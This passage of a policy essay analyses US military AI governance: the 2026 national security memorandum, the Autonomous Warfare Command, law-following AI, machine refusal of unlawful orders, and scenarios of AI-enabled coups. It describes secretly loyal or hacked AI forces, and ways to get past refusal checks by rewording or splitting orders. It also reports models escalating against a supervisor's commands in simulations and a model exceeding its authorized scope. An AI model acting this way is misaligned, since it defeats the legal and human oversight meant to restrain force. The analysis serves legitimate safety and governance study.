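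Ten projects are too few to show how common this is, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are clearer. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction.

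### The memorandum of 5 June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. Trump addressed it to the attorney general, the secretary of homeland security and the director of the FBI, among others, so it also matters for agencies that work mainly inside the United States.

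The memorandum directs these agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues the objectives they give it. It is controllable if they can monitor and correct it. Neither definition depends on who sets the objectives or whether they are lawful, but the same clause requires systems to comply with the law and government policy.

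Commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for how their people use AI. Agencies may not use it to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls this arrangement accountability under the "Constitutional chain of command". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the arrangement places responsibility inside the military chain of command and gives none to outside regulators.

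The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom leaders exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". An officer could argue that an order to defy a court has no lawful objective, so refusing it still respects the chain of command. But the memorandum does not specify who decides whether an objective is lawful, and in practice the executive's lawyers usually decide first.

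The definition is still harder to use because a clause near the end provides that the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Presidents routinely add such a clause to their directives. A person under unlawful surveillance could still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but could not rely on the memorandum's own prohibition. EPIC, a privacy organization, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

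### Taking the off switch away from suppliers

The memorandum gives far more detailed instructions about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system the troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, interprets this in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* as requiring agencies to put suitable clauses in their contracts.

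The rule applies to what a company can do, whatever its intentions. That would address the danger that Ukrainian troops reportedly faced at Beryslav, at least for AI systems. It is less clear whether a contract that forbids certain uses, as Anthropic's did, gives the supplier a "capability" to prevent use. Anthropic could not interrupt its model after delivery, but a soldier who obeyed the contract would have had to stop any forbidden use.

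A company that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies can lose its government contracts, including work as a subcontractor. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, many observers saw this rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. An agency head may exempt a company for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report the exemption within 30 days to the president's science and national security advisers. The directive on autonomous weapons sets no such time limit or reporting requirement for waivers of its senior review.

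The administration has a strong case on suppliers, since an elected government should be able to count on its equipment in a war. But the rule also prevents a judge from stopping an unlawful use by ordering the supplier to switch the system off. Agencies could meet both needs by keeping the switch in government hands and giving a second official, outside the operational chain, the duty to use it when a court orders a halt, but the memorandum does not provide for this.

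### The September deadline

The memorandum also ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The new version was supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, but news searches up to 2 December found no updated directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the text without publishing it. The defense act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members may know more than the public, but the committees cannot approve or reject the change.

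A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) posed six questions, about friendly fire, harm to foreign civilians, manipulation by enemies and relations with allies, and asked for answers by 26 June. He feared that the United States could lose its access to bases abroad after an accident with a hastily introduced weapon. His concerns are reasonable, but the letter, like the directive, is mostly about weapons that go wrong, and none of his questions was about an unlawful order or the use of such weapons inside the United States.

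Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, is less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had drafted the directive so that it could adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He is probably right that soldiers don't want weapons that might hit them, but that incentive doesn't stop an official from misusing a weapon that works well.

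In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets but did not release it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on an expected move from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

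### What an approval button shows

A person in the loop may do no more than press a button to approve what the software recommends. Whether this amounts to control depends on how much time the person has, what he can find out, and what happens to him if he says no.

According to NOTUS, Claude helped to organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That pace alone does not show that people had lost control. A single officer approving every attack could hardly have examined any of them, but twenty officers working in parallel could have spent almost half an hour on each.

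Time to review a target is of little use without independent information. Early in the same war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school. NOTUS reports that the school was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An officer who saw only that label could have approved the strike even after half an hour's thought. Nobody has shown that AI chose this target, and an officer with a paper list could have made the same mistake. But the strike illustrates why a record of human approval is weak evidence that anyone checked the decision.

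An unlawful order creates a similar problem. Suppose the screen labels the people around a legislature as rioters and omits the court ruling that protects their assembly. The operator can approve or reject each target but sees no reason to reject one. For the operator to have real control, the screen would have to show any court order or legal objection, and the operator would need a way to reach someone outside the unit.

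### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer will lead it. The United States already has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task. The most recent addition was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

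The new commander would report directly to the defense secretary. Combatant commanders normally use forces trained and equipped by the army, navy and other services. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" so that it can also develop and buy equipment. Special Operations Command already has such powers, and Directive 3000.09 lists its commander alongside the civilian heads of the services among those who develop autonomous weapons. Each service will also set up its own component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

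Until the command has a permanent head, Hegseth has put the work in the hands of Owen West, a former marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, as Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* reports. They run a team called Project Agincourt and report directly to him. A memo they issued on 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained, sets these dates:

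| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Send guidance to the forces and plan careers in robotics | 4 December 2026 |
| Consult Congress on the command's proposed powers | 31 December 2026 |
| Send Trump a choice of commander | 7 January 2027 |
| Reach initial operational capability | 1 October 2027 |

Vincent reports that a new unified command needs statutory authorization. But according to the memo, if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress authorized the reorganization of the 1940s in advance, but this time the Pentagon is ready to start without a vote, using powers the secretary already has. Congress still controls the money, and the Senate must confirm a four-star commander.

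The budget figures in the press cover much more than the new command. The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology, seeking to triple spending on autonomous warfare, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Yeni Şafak reports that Hegseth also urged Congress to pass a $350 billion package for defense in general.

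The command's approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces with industry, so regional commanders would presumably still order most attacks. But the new headquarters could gain great influence over how drones recognize an order and which limits their software contains. The services now run separate drone programs, so anyone who wanted to remove a limit from all of them would need help from many offices. Hegseth has also created a single manager for unmanned systems through the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*.

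Centralization would have advantages for civilian authority too. Congress could question one commander about the limits on the military's drones, and courts would know whom to order. Whether the change makes capture easier depends largely on who must agree before the command can alter the software across the force. Congress could specify whose agreement is needed in the law the Pentagon is asking it to pass.

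### The Senate's defense bill

Senators of both parties wanted this year's defense authorization act to restrict military AI. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of Directive 3000.09's testing rules into law for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving those weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests.

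In June 2026 the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. Both houses would have to agree on a final text before it went to the president.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Senator Mike Rounds warned that any policy on AI could be out of date within six months, and that the United States must be able to respond to its adversaries' new weapons. His point is a good reason to leave technical standards to a directive, which the Pentagon can revise quickly. It applies much less to a ban on tracking certain people, because better technology does not make such tracking more acceptable.

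The clause on human judgment would change little by itself. It repeats the directive's phrase without explaining it, so a future defense secretary could say that approving a list of a thousand targets is an appropriate level of judgment. The statute would, however, stop him from dropping the phrase by revising the directive, as he can now. The reporting duties would probably be more useful, since Congress has had little chance to learn how the weapons perform or how often people override them.

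### When the unlawful order comes from the top

The administration's case for obedience begins with elections. The memorandum describes an unbroken chain of accountability from the "democratic process" through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Voters choose the president, who directs the armed forces, and a person in the chain answers for each act. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself."

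This arrangement protects legislatures and courts as well as the president when the threat comes from subordinates or outsiders. A general would find it harder to march on Congress if his drones accepted only orders that came down the proper chain. A supplier could not stop a mission that Congress had authorized. Reliable machines might have prevented General MacArthur from crossing the Anacostia River against President Hoover's wishes in 1932.

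Suppose a president who has lost an election orders armed drones to keep members of Congress away from the Capitol, where they are due to count the electoral votes. A court forbids the operation. The president's lawyers write an opinion saying he is protecting a federal building, and he orders the military to go ahead.

Each rule then depends on someone he can direct or replace. The drones need senior approval for their new mission, but the deputy secretary waives that requirement, citing urgent military need. The commander exercises human judgment by choosing the area and the start time. The supplier cannot interfere. The drones are steerable and controllable, and they attack only the people the commander intends them to attack.

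An officer who objected could cite the memorandum's words about a "lawful objective" and, with more force, the court's order. But hesitation like that seen in Seoul would be less likely to stop the operation, because the defense secretary could choose in advance the few people needed to carry it out. The officers who obeyed would be accountable later, but the president could pardon them for federal crimes.

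The drones in this example are there to block the remedies for a lawless president: impeachment, the courts and the next election. Congress, for instance, cannot impeach a president if its members cannot meet. Supporters of the memorandum could reply that no military rule can solve this problem and that the solution has to come from those remedies. That reply fails here because the drones block them, but it is a serious argument against letting officers or companies decide for themselves which presidents to obey.

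Most of the critics' proposals would not solve it either. Horowitz wants legislation that makes a human central to decisions about force. Such a law would guarantee that at least one person could refuse, but the president could still choose that person.

The proposed ban on tracking protected groups and individuals comes closer, because it would forbid a particular use of AI no matter who ordered it. The president could not waive a statute the way the deputy secretary can waive a review, and an officer could look it up. Congress could similarly forbid the use of armed autonomous systems inside the United States unless it had voted for a specific deployment, perhaps with an exception for shooting down missiles and hostile aircraft. An officer would then only have to check whether Congress had voted, as with the Markey–Lieu bill on nuclear first use.

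## Machines that would refuse unlawful orders

Even if Congress banned armed drones around the Capitol, an officer who knew of the ban could still send them. Some legal scholars therefore want the machine itself to check whether an order is lawful and refuse it if not. The threat of a court-martial could not pressure such a machine into obeying. But it could assess orders using only the law and facts it received, and whoever maintained it could change which orders it refused.

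### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make the fullest case for machines that would refuse unlawful orders. They focus on AI agents, which they define as systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as well as an expert would. A law-following agent serves its user only within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps its boss, unless the boss might suffer for it.

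In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is behind in the polls secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, using code that imitates the style of foreign hackers, and steer it off a bridge. A human team might have included someone who feared prison or recognized the order as murder.

In another scenario, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden for damages, but if the warden is an AI agent, he probably cannot sue anyone, because the statute covers only persons, the state is immune, and the agent deceived the staff who withheld the medicine. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that when the law offers so little remedy for an unlawful act, the agent has to refuse to commit it.

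The law does not currently impose duties on software. One proposal would make an AI agent a "legal actor", with duties but no rights. Roughly, the agent would break the law if a person doing the same thing would break it. This is harder to apply to crimes that require intent or knowledge, and the proposal leaves open how courts should judge an agent's state of mind. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for existing legal analogues to this status, including one in Spain, and examines the technical obstacles to making an agent reliably obey the law.

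O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, rather than requiring an agent to obey every law. In a later report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that an agent should refuse both to follow illegal orders and to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

The agent also needs a way to decide what the law requires. If it relied on its own reasoning, it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them everywhere at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. American federal judges do something similar when they have to predict how a state's highest court would interpret state law. The agent would have to ignore the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon, since neither makes an act legal.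 But many rules that bind the executive never reach a court, so there may be no ruling to predict.

They do not want the agent to refuse whenever it has a doubt, and they leave open how much legal risk it may take. For government agents, they favor requiring proof, before deployment, that the agent follows the law, as do O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. Congress could back this up by requiring the government to run its agents only on chips that block uncertified agents.

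### Refusal on the battlefield

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard propose that future military robots refuse some lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. A robot would keep verifying the target and checking whether the expected harm to civilians was proportionate. It would also look for signs that the commander was acting out of revenge or self-preservation, and reject the order if it found any, even if the order complied with the law of war. A separate component would make each of these determinations.

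They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake, but acknowledge that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet. A robot that misread a commander's motives could likewise block a lawful order from an elected government. Their test is also mostly about the law of war, which barely covers actions against a parliament. An order to lock a parliament's doors, for example, might overthrow the constitution without injuring anyone.

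In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay published by the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies, Holland Michel is skeptical of machines refusing commands that conflict with a higher goal. Holland Michel argues that a person whom a machine stops from breaking the law has not chosen to follow it, but is doing "some third thing" that is neither complying nor disobeying, and that the more the machine takes over, the less able its user is to comply deliberately.

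Members of parliament locked out of their chamber would care much less about this loss than about getting in. But officers who expect the machine to catch unlawful orders may stop checking for themselves, a practical danger close to the one he describes. If someone then removes the refusal rule, nobody in the unit will be in the habit of checking orders.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law better than people do. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not require them to, so a soldier may hold back out of mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky worry that autonomous weapons would systematically use as much force as the law allows.

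The same difference matters outside war. Some soldiers in Seoul moved slowly in 2024 simply because they did not want to hurt anyone. A machine that treated the martial-law decree as valid would have sealed the assembly before members could vote.

### From a legal rule to a permitted act

O'Keefe and colleagues want the agent itself to reason about the law. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose adding an external check on the agent. Current technical protocols can show that an agent has permission to act, but not whether anyone had the legal authority to give that permission. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, addresses this problem, which is familiar from nuclear command. Their definition of an AI agent includes drones and autonomous weapons.

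The check works roughly as follows:

1. An independent registry records the AI system and ties it to an identified person or organization.
2. A "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can apply, is cryptographically attached to the system.
3. A clause in that document brings in the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply to each act, as they stand at that moment.
4. When the agent is about to act, software compares the act with the document. It applies some clauses mechanically and has to interpret the wording of others.
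5. A component called the legal interlock handles the resulting verdict and the record of it.
6. If necessary, the agent's authority can be revoked altogether, which the paper calls a legal kill switch.

In the invented case of the square, the court's ruling, if kept outside the drones, could block the commander's order without anyone reprogramming them, and the commander would not be able to delete it with the drones' administrator password. If the ruling set a boundary, the software would only need to compare coordinates. If it banned "clearing" the square but allowed the police to keep order, the software would have to interpret the ruling.

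But the ruling would have to reach the system before the commander's order did. The architecture is also largely untested. Its designers list empirical validation, a threat model and control of the registry among the open questions, and their discussion of its limits covers defense use.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two developers have already written rules for their models that resemble parts of these proposals. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In an early version from 2023, the company asked for the response least associated with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity", as O'Keefe and colleagues note.

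The much longer version of January 2026, *Claude's Constitution*, says that seizures of power have usually needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Claude's refusal is meant to provide a similar check. Claude is to judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts and elections, and acts openly. Claude must refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure even if Anthropic asks.

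In ordinary work, Claude gives the most weight to Anthropic's instructions, then to those of the business that deploys it, then to the user's, although the order is not strict. The constitution also limits how Claude may disobey. It may decline openly, like a conscientious objector, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it, so it is more like an officer who refuses an order than one who quietly delays it.

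OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. The ranking depends on who supplies and uses the product, not on public office, so a defense minister who types in a request is a user. The February 2025 version tells models to comply with applicable laws. Later that year OpenAI added limits that would cover much of what a coup involves, saying it would not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes.

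Neither document is a reliable guide to how military versions of the companies' models behave. Anthropic's applies only to its general-access models and says that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Those probably include Claude Gov, the version for defense and intelligence agencies. OpenAI's covers the models that power its products, but that does not establish how a version adapted for the Pentagon must behave.

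### Tests of refusal

O'Keefe and colleagues consider it unclear how well the companies' models follow the law in practice. They cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, which refused 85 to 99 percent of requests that broke its rules and complied with 71 to 85 percent of those that did not. The tests measured whether a chatbot would produce forbidden content, not whether it would refuse a commander's order during an operation.

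Military simulations come closer to the question, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes two. In one, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played military or foreign-policy decision-makers for rival nations while another model simulated the consequences. All five escalated, though they chose peaceful actions more often, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

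Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behavior in 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. In some simulations, models launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

These models are now old, and the simulations did not measure how often a model refuses an unlawful order. The simulations do show that readiness to disobey is not a safeguard in itself. A law-following weapon should depart from its commander's wishes only by doing less than the commander wants. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A model with that fault would be poorly suited to deciding when to depart from its instructions.

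None of these tests covers a weapon in service or a military version of a model, and there appears to be no published refusal rate for either. A useful test would give a system pairs of orders that differ in only one fact, such as whether a court has forbidden the operation. Testers could count how often the system obeyed unlawful orders and refused lawful ones.

### An order to seal a parliament

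Suppose a law-following system controls the barriers and patrol drones around a parliament. At 9:00 p.m., the interior minister orders it to seal the building until morning because of a bomb threat. Members are due to vote at 11:00 on ending a state of emergency. At 9:40, an administrative court orders the minister to let them in. At 10:10, a security court finds the threat credible and permits the closure. Neither court outranks the other, and the highest court will not sit until morning.

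The system might predict that the highest court is 70 percent likely to side with the members. If it is set to refuse any order that is more likely than not to be unlawful, it refuses. If it is set to refuse only when it is at least 95 percent sure, a rough equivalent of manifest illegality, it obeys. The legal analysis is the same in both cases, so whoever chose the threshold has decided whether the vote takes place.

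Waiting for the highest court to rule would also favor one side. If the barriers are already closed, a system that does nothing until morning keeps the members out.

The system can do better by separating the parts of the order:

| Part of the order | Administrative court | Security court | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep strangers out | No objection | Permits | Obey |
| Search everyone who enters | No objection, if quick | Permits | Obey |
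| Keep members out until morning | Forbids | Permits | Refuse |

The courts disagree less than they seem to, because the security court permitted the closure but did not require it. Letting the members in therefore disobeys the minister but neither court.

The minister's description of the order may still be true, and members who enter could die. But a minister worried only about a bomb should accept a vote in another hall. If he also ordered the drones to block the way there, that would be good reason to doubt his explanation. The members are also better placed to decide whether to take the risk than a minister whose emergency powers they may be about to end.

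If the security court had *ordered* the closure, the system could not obey both courts, and a machine should not have to invent a constitutional principle to choose between them. Parliament could pass a law in advance that lets members enter when court orders conflict and lets the speaker move the sitting if there is danger. The system would then only have to confirm that the rulings were genuine and that the people at the door were members.

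### Can machines make legal judgments?

A common objection is that applying the law takes more than matching facts to rules. Judges weigh purposes and consequences, and their written opinions often omit part of their reasoning, so the opinions are imperfect training data. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules correctly about 82 percent of the time but recalled them correctly only 59 percent of the time.

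Models have improved since then. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the workshop proceedings that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022. They also discuss research in which models and ordinary people judged whether someone had been negligent in not taking a precaution. Both gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost. This similarity is encouraging because American military law also uses the standard of what a person of ordinary sense would have known, but judging negligence is very different from judging whether a minister's order is lawful.

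The objection is strong against a machine that must interpret the whole constitution, but much weaker against one that checks whether a legislature has voted. In Seoul, such a check would have helped after the assembly voted, but not in the hours before, when the soldiers' hesitation mattered most.

### Would armies buy weapons that refuse?

O'Keefe and colleagues themselves expect demand for "henchmen", AI systems that would break the law for their users, since every legal limit makes a system less useful to its user in some way. An army also has to worry that an enemy could forge a court order and disable its drones during a battle.

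If unlawful orders are rare, even a fairly accurate system could be wrong most of the times it refuses. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and a system refuses 99 percent of unlawful orders and 1 percent of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would correctly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse 999. About ten in eleven refusals would be mistakes, and officers would soon learn to override them. If the system wrongly refused only one lawful order in 10,000, it would make about 10 such mistakes, and more than nine in ten refusals would be correct.

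A short list of forbidden acts should make that lower error rate easier to reach. The list could include blocking legislators from meeting, or using armed drones on a crowd after a court has forbidden it. If the list applied only inside the country, it would not affect missile defenses or most battlefield weapons. Courts would have to authenticate their orders as carefully as the military authenticates a president's.

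Grimal and Pollard expect the law of war to push commanders toward machines that would refuse unlawful orders, because it requires commanders to take precautions in an attack. That requirement gives an army little reason to buy a machine that would protect its own parliament. An American supplier also takes a legal risk by offering one, since the D.C. Circuit treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation of the product. The president's June memorandum requires AI systems to comply with the law, but it also calls for them to be controllable.

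Congress would therefore probably have to make refusal a condition of funding. A president might argue that this interfered with his authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that constitutional question open.

### False descriptions

A commander who expects the machine to refuse an order can lie to it. In the campaign bus scenario, he could say that the passenger was a terrorist. The system might be unable to detect the lie, just as nobody who approved the strike on the school in Iran could have learned from the target's label that it was a school.

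He could also divide the operation into tasks that each look harmless, ordering one drone to patrol a road, another to watch a gate, and a third system to cut the power to a building for repairs. Grimal and Pollard's design could make this easier, because each component makes only one determination and may never receive the whole plan. A monitor with access to every order would be better at detecting the pattern, but whoever ran it would learn everything the force was doing.

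Another weakness is vulnerability to repeated attempts. If a system refuses an unlawful order 99 percent of the time and a commander tries 50 different wordings, each with an independent chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. Soldiers would remember the first order and grow suspicious. A machine could have similar protection if it kept a record that the commander could not erase and a second official had to approve any new attempt after a refusal.

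A security system that received records of votes and court orders directly from parliament and the courts could detect a minister's false claim that a vote had never happened. Those records would not expose an invented bomb threat, so the system could also require a named official to sign a statement of the facts. The official could still lie, but the signature would give prosecutors evidence, and some officials might refuse to sign. The requirement would do little to deter anyone who expected a pardon.

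### Who writes the refusal rule

The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues would give great power to whoever interprets the law for the machines. They imagine a single district judge changing the interpretation that every law-following agent has to apply, and suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. That would reduce the influence of one eccentric judge, but not the influence of the officials and engineers who turn the ruling into software.

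| Refusal rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Legislatures and courts, but also whoever trains the model and sets its threshold for refusing |
| Robot rules of engagement | Presumably the military that writes them |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | Legislatures and courts, but also those who draft the legal instruments and run the registry |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic |
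| Model Spec | OpenAI |

Someone who controls only which orders machines refuse has less power than a commander, because he can stop an operation but not start one. Stopping one can still decide a coup. If the drones defending a parliament refused to act because someone had labeled its defense unlawful, the attackers would not need to command the drones.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Unlike the soldiers in Seoul, a thousand drones running the same software would probably all refuse or all obey, so changing one file could determine what all of them do.

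Parliament could limit this power by writing the short list of forbidden acts into a statute and requiring several independently appointed officials to approve any change to the software that applies it. The list would have to be public so that members could see if it began to protect the government instead of them, though publishing it would not reveal a secret loyalty in the model itself.

The rule would also have to keep working after each software update. Anthropic made Claude Gov less likely to refuse by training a different version, for reasons unrelated to a coup. A defense ministry could ask a supplier for the same kind of change and describe it as fixing false refusals. Unless someone outside the ministry tested each new version before it went into service, parliament might not learn of the change until the machines stopped its members from entering the building.

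## Coups carried out with AI: the scenario and the proposed safeguards

Machines that wrongly keep legislators out of their chamber are more dangerous if a leader has enough of them to do without soldiers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how that could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their report is about AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. The plotters in its scenarios are people, chiefly heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

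### Why a coup might no longer need soldiers

The argument's first premise is that nobody can carry out a coup alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and a working economy. In established democracies, soldiers are mostly loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so military coups are very rare there, as Singh's coordination account would predict.

Coup plotters still need cooperation after they take power. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because discontent was so widespread in society.

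The second premise is that advanced AI could do these people's work. Human recruits have loyalties of their own, but whoever sets up an AI system can decide whom it obeys. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two ways this could go wrong. A system with a singular loyalty openly puts one person's orders above the law and other authorities. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its official authority but is secretly disposed to serve someone else. A third danger is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI and so can outplan everyone else.

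A president can ask for armed AI systems that are loyal to him personally without admitting to any bad intention. He is the commander in chief, and Davidson points out that nobody has expected drones to check whether their orders were legal. In one of the report's scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't make clear which comes first, so the robots obey illegal orders in some situations.

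The third premise is that competition and crises push armies to deploy such systems quickly. If AI speeds up weapons research, an army that delays deployment to settle whom its machines should obey may fall behind a rival. Warnings about coups also sound theoretical to generals who can see the rival's new drones.

Plotters would need to automate only part of the army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out. Davidson thinks machines secretly loyal to the plotters could be enough if they made up a tenth of the force and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

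The argument is weakest where it moves from what AI could do to what an army would accept. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and that military systems will face close scrutiny. They argue only that a determined leader or a frightened country might override that scrutiny.

### Four military routes

| Route | What goes wrong | Who is best placed to use it | Does the army have to be automated first? |
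|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | The machines follow one person's orders, even illegal ones | A head of state or senior officer | Yes |
| Secret loyalties | The machines pass their tests but serve a hidden master | The head of an AI company | Yes |
| Hacking | An attacker disables some machines and takes control of others | A small group with far better AI than anyone else | Yes |
| Secret build-up | Someone builds a separate force before the government notices | A head of state or the head of an AI company | No |

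The first route needs the least technology beyond the machines. Davidson observes that a president can do everything openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step, so there is no secret to discover. The imaginary president who sent armed drones to the Capitol was in this position.

A company would find it harder to hide a loyalty in its model, because someone might test an old copy years later and discover it. Davidson also doubts that a general-purpose model would control every weapon directly. An army would have hundreds of specialized systems, and its contractors would review their designs. A loyalty hidden in one company's model would have to carry over into those systems and get past the reviews.

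Hacking would become easier if many weapons shared software, because one weakness could affect most of the force. The secret build-up is the most distant of the four routes, since it depends on AI that can design and manufacture weapons with almost no people.

AI could also assist an ordinary coup. In one scenario, officers break into an advice system that most of the military uses and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. The system would serve the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account of "making a fact".

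### Which premises current systems meet

The first premise clearly holds today. In Seoul, the soldiers' hesitation mattered because Yoon had no other way to empty the chamber.

No army can yet replace its soldiers with machines that do everything soldiers do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in 2025 that all three of their risk factors for a coup carried out with AI depended on AI much more advanced than existed then. AI systems have improved considerably since, and American forces have used Claude to help organize attacks in Iran, but people still gave the orders.

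Banerjee and Aarne judged in *AI Integrity* (June 2026) that AI models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to act on a secret loyalty by scheming on someone's behalf. They thought this could change in the near future, and companies have since released stronger models.

Exclusive access exists in a mild form. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) says a recent executive order gives parts of the American government new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. AI companies have their own models even earlier. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. Outsiders would struggle to find out what those systems could do.

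The third premise is the closest to being true, as the Pentagon's readiness to start its Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress suggests.

AI could also remove the need for human cooperation in government offices long before it does so in the army. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison became public because people inside the government spoke up. An AI system built to protect secrets would not report abuses by default, so officials might prefer to give it their most controversial work. Such systems could help a president hide abuses.

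### Twenty commanders and one model

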